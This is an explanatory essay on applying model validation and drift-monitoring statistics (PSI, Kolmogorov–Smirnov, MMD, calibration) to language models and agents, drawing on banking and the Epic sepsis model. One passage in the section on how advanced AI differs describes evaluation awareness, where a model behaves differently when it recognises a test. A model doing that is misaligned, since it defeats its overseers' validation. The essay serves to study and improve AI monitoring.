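# Applying machine learning model validation techniques to the monitoring of advanced AI systems

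## What it means to validate and monitor a machine learning model

Developers build a machine learning model by fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Reading the finished program therefore does not show whether it works, so the organisations that rely on it have to test it. Validation means checking that a model is fit for its intended use, using evidence kept apart from training. Monitoring means measuring the model repeatedly once it is in use. Banks do both with the models that score borrowers, and hospitals do both with the models that flag patients at risk.

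These methods were developed for models with a single task, such as calculating a risk score from a patient's record. Advanced AI, which here means general-purpose language models and the agents built on them to carry out multi-step tasks, is used for many different tasks. How much of the older practice applies to these systems is an open question, and it helps to begin with the assumptions behind that practice.

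### Training, validation and test data

A developer usually starts with past cases that have known answers and splits them into three sets. Training data determine the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers. Validation data guide choices such as when to stop training or how high a score must be to set off an alarm. The developer does not use the test set until the model is final. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that any cases a developer consults while still deciding what to change are development data, whatever they are called. The term "validation data" is therefore unfortunate, because a good score on such data does not validate a model in the wider sense.

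Test data is kept separate because models can overfit, meaning they learn quirks of the data used to build them that new data won't have. The first rule in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) is therefore that the test set must be drawn independently of everything used to build the model. Otherwise the two sets share patterns that the wider population lacks, and the model's score is too high.

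Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) sets out why the trick works. Draw $m$ test cases independently from the same distribution that the model will meet in use, where "distribution" means the whole pattern of which cases turn up, how often, and with what answers. Write $e$ for the model's true error rate and $\hat{e}$ for its error rate on the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, then gives

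$$P(|\hat{e} - e| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 test cases, the measured error rate has at least a 95% probability of being within 4.3 percentage points of the true one. With 10,000 cases, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points. The calculation of this margin uses no information about the model, so the guarantee is the same for a two-line rule and an enormous neural network that no one understands.

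With 18 test cases, the margin is 32 points, which is almost no guarantee. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example of a test set this size, in which about three cases should be positive. An unlucky draw may contain only one, and the model can then score 17 out of 18, or 94.4%, while the developer learns almost nothing about whether it detects positive cases. Another draw from the same data can give 77.8%.

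More cases fix that problem, but they don't help when the test set comes from the wrong distribution. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected it from university students. A classifier could have told the patients and students apart almost perfectly, including on held-out samples from the same collection. But the two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking habits. In a clinic, where sick and healthy patients are all older men, most of those differences would disappear and the classifier would no longer be accurate.

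### Three questions about a loan model

Suppose a bank has fitted a model to past loans to predict which borrowers will default. It held back 1,000 loans for testing, 100 of which ended in default.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model is useful, because a model that never predicts default is right about 900 of the 1,000 loans. The bank also has to measure how many of the 100 defaulters the model catches and how many good borrowers it rejects. The bank will also want the model to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about one in ten of the applicants it gives a 10% risk should default.

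Validation also tests whether the model is fair across groups. The model might wrongly flag 5% of good borrowers in one group and 15% in another, a difference that the overall error rate doesn't show. Checking for this takes a lot of data. If a minority group accounts for 80 of the test loans and 8 of the defaults, the bank again has only a very small sample for that group.

The world may have changed since the bank collected its data. For example, a model fitted during a boom may be used in a recession. The model's use may also cause the change. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants catch on and soon all wear Oxfords, without becoming any more creditworthy.

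The bank needs ground truth labels, the correct answer for each case, to answer any of these questions fully. It gets them only after a loan has run for months or years, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Three ways for a distribution to shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which somebody validated a model and the data it now meets. Write $x$ for the inputs (income, debts, symptoms) and $y$ for the answer (default or not, ill or not). The joint distribution of the two splits into factors in two ways:

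$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which factor moves.

In input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, which may slowly cause a model that grades people by income to stop working. Even if the relationship between income and repayment hasn't changed, the model now has to score incomes that were rare in its training data.

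In label shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Medical diagnosis is the standard example, since diseases cause symptoms. During a flu epidemic, a larger share of patients have flu, but flu causes the same fever and cough as before. A model fitted in a season with little flu will underestimate the probability that a patient has it.

In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. After an economic shock, for example, a loan applicant is a worse risk than one with the same income and debts was a year earlier.

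Each kind of shift needs a different repair. For input shift, a developer can reweight the old labelled cases, giving more weight to those whose inputs have become more common and less to those whose inputs have become rarer. This needs only unlabelled new inputs, but it fails if new kinds of cases appear that never occurred before, because their weight would be infinite. For label shift, a developer who knows how often the model confuses one answer with another can use its current predictions to estimate how common each answer has become. Concept shift requires collecting new labels. Dive into Deep Learning gives the absurd example of every cat becoming a dog overnight and every dog a cat, while the pictures stay the same. No test that looks only at the pictures can detect this change.

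### Validation in banks

US banking has a well-developed scheme for putting these ideas into routine practice. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued jointly in 2011, defines validation as verifying that models perform as expected, in line with their design objectives and business uses. Validation has three core parts.

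Reviewers assess the conceptual soundness of a model's design by asking whether the data, assumptions and choice of variables make sense for its purpose. According to *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), this work includes looking for missing incomes and impossible credit scores, and preferring variables whose effect runs in one clear direction, such as income, where a higher value generally means a better credit score.

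Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. The bank checks whether staff are using it as intended and whether changes in products, clients or markets require adjusting or replacing it. The bank also has to verify that any extension of the model beyond its original scope is valid.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. Back-testing, one form of it, makes this comparison for a period the developers did not use and over the same horizon as the forecast, so testing a model that predicts default within twelve months requires twelve months of outcomes.

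A held-out test is only one part of outcomes analysis, and it assumes that the model will be used on data from the same distribution as the test data. One purpose of reviewing conceptual soundness is to catch models that would fail if that assumption is false. The footwear model would do well on held-out loans from before its launch, but a credit officer who read its list of variables would reject it.

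Much of SR 11-7 is about the people who validate and oversee models. Validators should generally have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it is found valid. They also need enough competence and influence to force changes, which the regulators call "effective challenge". Banks should review each model at least once a year, including those they buy from vendors. If a lack of data rules out one of the usual tools, senior managers should know and consider restricting the model's use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 text in April 2026, keeps the three parts but excludes generative and agentic AI.

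### The Epic sepsis model

The standard example of validation going wrong is a model for predicting sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients do much better if treatment starts early, so the model continually recalculates each patient's risk. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

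Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In 2021 a team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an external validation, meaning a test by outsiders on their own patients. They found an AUC of 0.63 across nearly 40,000 hospitalisations, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and flagged almost one in five of all patients. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff had to examine eight people to find one case.

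Epic's figures drew on so many encounters that sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap. Singh attributed it to the labels. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although an early warning is meant to come before they recognise it.

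A later study of 77,000 patients shows how much this mattered. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay counted. That fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, about as good as guessing, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

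Epic objected that the 2021 team had set the alert threshold too low for ordinary ward staff and had skipped the tuning that a hospital does before going live. The threshold objection is fair with regard to the number of false alarms, but it cannot explain the drop in AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and he thought only one of the definitions was useful to patients. A developer can therefore calculate a model's performance correctly on a held-out set and still validate the model for a task that isn't useful.

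The sepsis model's performance also depended on where it was used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83 across several external validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once.

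*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of the first Covid-19 cases. Part of the rise came from cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients in the hospitals, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 because nurses complained that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the episode to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which makes it at least partly a concept shift.

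The second version of Epic's sepsis model, available since 2022, is an improvement on the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. But the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a threshold that suits one hospital can be badly wrong for another. The AUC also depended on what was scored, falling to between 0.72 and 0.83 when the researchers scored every prediction during a stay instead of one result per patient.

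### Where advanced AI differs

The sepsis model had faults, but it was easy to check. It produced one number about one condition, and within days the patient's record showed whether that number was any good. Language models lack several of these advantages.

Advanced AI systems produce open-ended output. SR 11-7 covers only methods whose output is quantitative, but a language model that drafts a discharge summary produces prose. Two good summaries of the same hospital stay may share almost no sentences, so there is no answer key to grade them against. Either a person has to read them or a second language model has to score them, and that second model also needs to be validated.

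Large language models also have no single task or population. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that hospitals monitor models on the expectation that they will decay, because each model learned a single task from a bounded group of patients, and the patients change. A language model had no such group. Its training data are vast and often undisclosed, and most clinical work probably lies outside them, so there is no obvious original input distribution $P(x)$ to compare with the new one. Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring each capability, such as summarising, by pooling results from every task that uses it. In their hypothetical hospital, missing information is too rare in any one type of document to be noticed, but it becomes noticeable when the hospital combines three types. The proposal is reasonable, but they report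 no trial of it.

The provider can change the model. In all three kinds of shift, the world changes while the model stays the same, and Hoeffding's guarantee covers only the model that was tested. A hospital or bank that rents a language model may not know when the developer has updated its weights, the parameters learned in training. After such an update, the earlier validation results are for a different model from the one in use.

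A language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A credit model gives the same applicant the same score in a test as in use. But if a language model acts on cues that occur only in tests, its test cases no longer come from the distribution it will meet in use, however carefully the tester sampled them.

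## Statistical tests for distribution shift, and what they assume

A bank learns whether its loan model was right only after the loans have run for about a year. For an earlier warning, it can compare this month's applicants with those used to develop the model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes this comparison as a way to validate a credit model "to some extent" before the outcomes are known.

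A drift test compares a recent sample with a sample from the reference distribution (the data taken as normal). It measures how far apart the two are and alerts someone when the difference reaches a set threshold. A company that runs a chatbot can test its users' prompts with the same mathematics used for loan applicants, but it is less clear what an alert would mean.

### The population stability index

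The population stability index, or PSI, is close to an industry standard in credit scoring. The analyst sorts cases into categories and compares each category's expected share $e_i$, taken from the reference sample, with its actual share $a_i$ in the recent one:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

No term in the population stability index (PSI) can be negative, so growth in one category never cancels shrinkage in another. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher requires action.

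Suppose a chatbot's operator sorts conversations into three topics:

| Topic | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing help | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Programming | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Medical questions | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

This counts as little change on the customary scale. But medical questions have grown by half, which matters a great deal if the operator validated the chatbot mainly on writing help. The index is even less sensitive to changes in rarer topics. If questions about overdoses rise tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 1,000, they add about 0.002 to the index.

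The customary PSI levels also ignore the number of cases. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that no theory ties these levels to a particular false alarm rate, and recommends a calibrated rule instead. Its test statistic is the PSI multiplied by $nm/(n+m)$, where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of cases in the two samples. If nothing has changed and the samples are reasonably large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom, where $r$ is the number of categories. For three topics and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 5.99.

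The shift in the table passes that threshold once each sample holds 191 conversations. With only 100 in each, chance alone would produce an index this large about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size, the operator needs about 300 in each sample. A test's minimum detectable change is the smallest real change it would detect with a stated probability. Until someone has calculated it, a result of no shift is weak evidence that nothing changed.

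Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million conversations in each sample, a shift of 0.15 percentage points from writing help to medical questions is statistically significant, though few operators would act on it. This is why du Pisanie and colleagues see some merit in rules of thumb, which are otherwise hard to justify. A reasonable compromise is to use the calibrated test to decide whether a change is real and the shares to decide whether it is big.

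Another weakness of the PSI is that it is undefined if a category is empty in one of the samples, as happens when chatbot users take up an entirely new topic. For such cases, Ba suggests the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each sample with the average of the two.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

To calculate a PSI for a quantity such as prompt length, the analyst first has to cut it into bins, and the result depends on where the cuts fall. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every length $x$, work out the share of prompts that are no longer than $x$, once in the reference sample and once in the recent one. The test statistic is the widest gap between the two shares:

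$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|.$$

Suppose 60% of the reference prompts have at most 200 words but only 45% of the recent ones do, and the gap is no wider at any other length. Then $D$ is 0.15. With $n$ prompts in each sample, chance produces a gap above roughly $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ about 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.15 is significant at the 5% level if each sample has at least about 165 prompts.

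The test handles one number at a time. Suppose long prompts used to be about programming and short ones about health, and now the reverse is true. The distribution of lengths and the share of each topic can both stay the same, so separate tests of each will not detect the change.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

For text, analysts usually start by using a neural network to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) describes testing for drift in text with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole embeddings at once.

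It needs a measure of similarity between two embeddings, called a kernel. The usual one is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The analyst averages the similarity over pairs of reference texts ($x, x'$), over pairs of recent texts ($y, y'$), and over pairs with one text from each sample:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

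If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, the result is 0.08.

No simple formula shows whether a discrepancy of 0.08 is large, so analysts commonly use a permutation test, as *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) explains. They pool all the texts, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculate the discrepancy, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 random splits produce a discrepancy of at least 0.08, one that large would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time.

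The result depends heavily on $\sigma$ and the embedding. A tiny $\sigma$ makes every text look unlike every other, and a huge one makes them all look alike. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same test can give different results on different representations of the data. For example, an embedding that captures topics well may miss a change in tone.

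Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, shows that a drift test can perform very poorly with its default settings. The experiment used census records with 14 features and shifted only age, by up to 20 years. MMD with its default kernel caught almost none of these shifts, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. The other 13 features may have masked the change in age. Embeddings have far more than 14 dimensions, and Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that tests can lose power as dimensions are added.

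### False alarms

A test with a 5% false alarm rate will go off about once in 20 times when nothing has changed. For $K$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^K.$$

If no shift has occurred and each test uses a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% for 20 metrics on a single day and 79% for one metric checked daily for 30 days, assuming the tests are independent. An operator who checks 20 metrics daily for 30 days should expect about 30 false alarms.

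Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift by drawing each day's batch from the reference data. An alarm set to go off at a population stability index (PSI) of 0.2 did so on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 29 days with 100, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two days with 200. With larger batches it almost never went off. Sampling variation explains much of this pattern. With ten bins and a large reference sample, the PSI of unchanged data averages about $9/m$ for a batch of $m$ cases, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.045 for a batch of 200.

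The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD tests raised false alarms on an average of fewer than 0.5 days out of 30. This is suspiciously low, because even a single test at the 5% level should raise them on about 1.5 days. Something in the set-up probably pushed the false alarm rate below its nominal level, so these figures are not a reliable forecast for real monitoring.

Statisticians have standard corrections for running many tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 metrics, a metric raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.25%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ba prefers, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most its rank times 0.25%. It raises an alarm for that metric and every metric ranked before it. This limits the expected share of alarms that are false and misses fewer real changes than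 the Bonferroni correction.

Either way, the operator loses sensitivity. In the three-topic example, a Bonferroni correction for 20 metrics doubles the threshold to 11.98, so the operator needs about 380 conversations in each sample instead of 191. Monitoring also has no planned end, so the operator has no final number of tests by which to divide the significance level. Dolin and colleagues point to newer procedures that control false alarms however many times the operator runs the test.

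All these calculations assume that the cases within each sample are independent. That is roughly true of loan applicants, but one chatbot user may send ten prompts about the same illness. If every user sends ten prompts on a single topic and the operator counts prompts, the false alarm rate of the three-topic test is about 74% instead of 5%. Sampling one prompt per user fixes this. Agents make the problem worse, since one automated job can send thousands of nearly identical requests.

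### A detected shift need not do harm

Dolin and colleagues treat "the data have changed" and "the model has got worse" as separate hypotheses. An operator can test whether the data have changed using only the inputs, but needs correct answers for at least some recent cases to test whether performance has fallen by more than some tolerance.

Inputs often shift without a change in the outcome that the model predicts. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that counts an applicant's recent credit enquiries. A new lender enters the market and looks up the whole population for a marketing campaign. This adds one enquiry to everyone's file, which shifts the input for every customer without making anyone less likely to repay.

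Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured how common such cases are among 14 shifts in real datasets. Their models were general-purpose classifiers for tabular data, though two of the datasets consisted of text embeddings. Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points in seven shifts. They called these shifts harmful and the other seven benign. An MMD test on batches of 128 cases caught between 68% and 100% of the harmful batches. But it also raised an alarm nearly every time on five of the seven benign shifts, including one where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

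Their own monitor does better. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while still getting a small labelled set right. If that is easy, the new cases are probably unfamiliar to the model. With one of the two models they tried, the monitor caught six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and raised no alarm on at least 76% of batches in four of the benign ones. On two other benign shifts, it raised an alarm on every batch. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a monitor of this type can't be perfect. A model's accuracy changes only as cases move into or out of the region where it makes mistakes, but the monitor also reacts to movement elsewhere.

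Harm without a detectable shift is the more dangerous combination. If regulators withdraw a drug, patients may keep asking a chatbot the same questions about it, but the chatbot's old answer is now wrong. This is a concept shift, and no test of the prompts can detect it. Such a test would also miss the provider replacing the underlying model overnight, because the prompts would not change.

One response is to test only for harmful shifts rather than for any shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests directly whether a model's average loss has risen too far above its normal level, though this again requires some correct answers.

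### Does a language model have a reference distribution?

Dolin and colleagues say that their framework does not cover language models. Kellogg and colleagues, whose proposal for hospitals appears in the previous section, argue that the usual reason for monitoring input drift does not apply to these models.

A language model has no original group of patients against which to measure drift, and it can summarise clinical documents that were probably unlike its training data from the start. If the model worked on unfamiliar inputs when it was first deployed, a further change in the inputs is no particular reason to expect its performance to decline.

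This is a good argument against using the *training data* as the reference distribution, but a hospital can use its validation data instead. Suppose it validated a language model on 500 discharge summaries from adult cardiology, and the children's ward then starts using the model. The validation result does not cover the ward's documents, whatever the model was trained on. Hoeffding's guarantee, too, concerns only the test cases and the cases met in use. A drift test against the 500 summaries can therefore show when the hospital is using the model on documents unlike those in the validation.

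Kellogg and colleagues allow for monitoring drift. They expect a language model to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict, which is a reason to notice when the population changes. Their table of things to monitor includes "input robustness and feature drift" for every capability. But their argument removes the presumption that drift means worse performance, and the results of Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this presumption was already doubtful for models that classify tabular data.

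Their alternative is to pool results from every task that uses the same capability. The three tasks in their hypothetical hospital are summarising hospital stays, drafting notes from recorded consultations, and writing discharge instructions for patients. Pooling makes the missing information noticeable, and staff trace it to inputs above a certain length. They then add a step that shortens long inputs, which fixes the problem in all three tasks.

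Pooling documents across tasks makes a rise in the fault rate easier to detect. Suppose each of three tasks produces 300 documents a month, and the share that lack something important doubles from 1% to 2%. Each task then has six faulty documents instead of three, but at the old rate chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time. Across all three tasks there are 18 faulty documents instead of nine, and chance alone would produce 18 or more only about 0.5% of the time.

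Pooling can also hide a fault. If the rate triples in the discharge instructions and stays the same elsewhere, the chance of seeing at least nine faulty instructions would have been about 0.4% had the rate not changed. The pooled count would be 15 instead of the expected nine, and the corresponding probability is about 4%, which would not be significant after correcting for monitoring several capabilities. The proposal therefore depends on faults being shared across tasks that use the same capability, as Kellogg and colleagues assume in their hypothetical hospital.

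They offer no data on how often this happens, and the version published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026 leaves the alarm thresholds and how often to check to future work. Human readers or an AI judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs) also have to notice the missing information first.

### Comparing a model with its own past

Another possible reference is the model's own earlier behaviour. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), who work at a Spanish bank and a Spanish insurer, develop a version of this idea in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. Their method needs no access to the model's internals.

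The tester fixes a prompt and all the settings, then runs it perhaps 100 times, each time in a fresh session. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers vary. The tester sorts them into a few outcomes, such as "low risk", "medium risk" and "high risk", and records the share of each. Later the tester repeats the procedure and measures how far the shares have moved, for example by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

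$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |a_i - e_i|.$$

This restores a usable reference, and it is better than the one banks have in one respect, because the tester controls the inputs. A change in the shares beyond random variation therefore has to come from the model or the software around it. Separate sessions also make the answers roughly independent, although a customer of a closed model can't verify that. The calibrated PSI test then applies to the outcome shares without modification. The method can also detect the overnight replacement that a test of the prompts misses.

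Garcia-Lorite and Merino vary the prompt given to one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and have not yet followed any model over time. Their experiments show that the share of responses each answer receives is sensitive to the prompt. Asked 50 times for the best music album ever, at the lowest randomness setting they used, the model chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* 10%. When the prompts also said that the user was American, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 36% of the time. A monitor therefore has to hold every detail of the test constant, including whether background information comes in the same message as the question.

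Fifty runs are also too few for a reliable alarm. In describing its results, the study counted a difference of more than six percentage points as a change. Two batches of 50 from an unchanged model with a 90/10 split would differ by more than that about a quarter of the time. With a test at the 5% significance level, the share of *Abbey Road* responses would have to rise from 10% to about 33% to give an 80% chance of detection. With 300 runs in each batch, a rise to about 18% would be enough. Rare behaviour is even harder to detect, since a response that never appears in 300 runs may still occur up to 1% of the time.

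The proposal allows comparison with either the previous period or a stored baseline from the start. Detecting gradual change requires the stored baseline, because a model whose refusal rate fell by half a percentage point a day would look stable from one day to the next.

Sorting answers into outcomes introduces its own error. In one experiment, the model had to classify a borrower whose debt payments were 40% of income, which is medium risk under the rules in the prompt. With one wording of the question, some answers began with "High risk" but gave the correct rating a few lines later. Those answers were wrong if scored by their opening words, but every answer to that wording was right when scored in full.

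Fixed prompts can't detect a change in what users ask, so an operator would still want a drift test on real conversations. A distance of zero also doesn't mean that the answers are good. A model that called this borrower high risk in every run in January and does the same in June has not drifted, even if that rating is wrong.

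## Measuring accuracy when correct answers are scarce

A drift test can show that a chatbot's users are asking different questions, but finding out whether its answers have got worse requires knowing which answers are right. For some kinds of work this becomes known later, as when a loan defaults, a patient develops sepsis, or a program passes or fails its tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most of the benchmarks developers report also have answers that can be checked, because they consist of multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code.

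Later events rarely show whether open-ended work was done correctly. Nothing that happens to a patient shows whether an AI-written discharge summary left out something important, so a doctor has to read it against the record. At ten minutes each, 500 summaries take 83 hours, and the hospital has to start again when the provider changes the model. Practitioners also complain about missing labels, as a later section describes. When labels are scarce, an operator can use the model's own confidence, an AI judge, or a few human labels combined with many machine labels. All three methods need some human labels, so the operator has to work out how many to collect.

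### The model's own confidence

An operator could estimate a chatbot's accuracy without labels by averaging the chatbot's stated confidence, if the chatbot were calibrated on the questions it now receives. For example, 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence would have to be correct.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of answers $n_b$:

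$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|.$$

Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 9 points. An operator who relied on average confidence would expect 78% accuracy, but actual accuracy is 69%.

A low ECE on validation data isn't enough for monitoring. A model with 70% accuracy and a constant confidence of 70% has an ECE of zero. If its accuracy then falls to 50%, its confidence stays at 70%, so an operator tracking average confidence won't notice the drop. A chatbot that gives outdated advice about a withdrawn drug would probably sound as sure as it did before the withdrawal.

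Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 did cover calibration and showed that training on human feedback had made it worse.

Outside measurements vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence. That comparison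 is a bit unfair, because the Brier score also penalises a calibrated model for being unsure. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.21. But no calibrated model has an expected score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's confidence was far off.

The two best models in that test are poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists calibration errors from February 2026 of 50 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46 for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the contrast probably comes from the choice of questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that contributors had to submit questions that several leading models had failed, which favours questions that models get wrong while sounding sure. The encyclopedia article also cites an estimate that about 30% of the official answers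 to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. When an official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the correct one is scored as overconfident.

Other tests give figures in between. On a task about mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for Gemini 3. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated 98% confidence on average, but they were right 97% and 84% of the time, respectively. A model's calibration depends on the questions it is asked, so an operator can't assume that a benchmark figure applies to real traffic.

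### Overconfident agents

Agents do worse, at least on programming tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 such tasks. They then asked an agent built on the same model to review each solution and estimate the probability that it worked.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
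| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An analyst with some labelled runs can correct a model's average confidence. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success, cut the ECE of the GPT reviewer from 0.42 to 0.01. But that reviewer scored a successful solution above a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its corrected confidence must therefore be close to 35% for almost every task, which makes it nearly as uniform as that of the model that always gives 70%.

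This is a serious problem for monitoring. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates during runs, the averages for runs that later succeeded and runs that failed differed by at most five points. So if the success rate fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, average confidence would fall by at most one point.

Harder tasks have a similar effect. In *Blind Spots* (2026), agents forecast their success on command-line tasks before starting them. The forecasts were too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark the agents lowered their forecasts, but their success fell further, and the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

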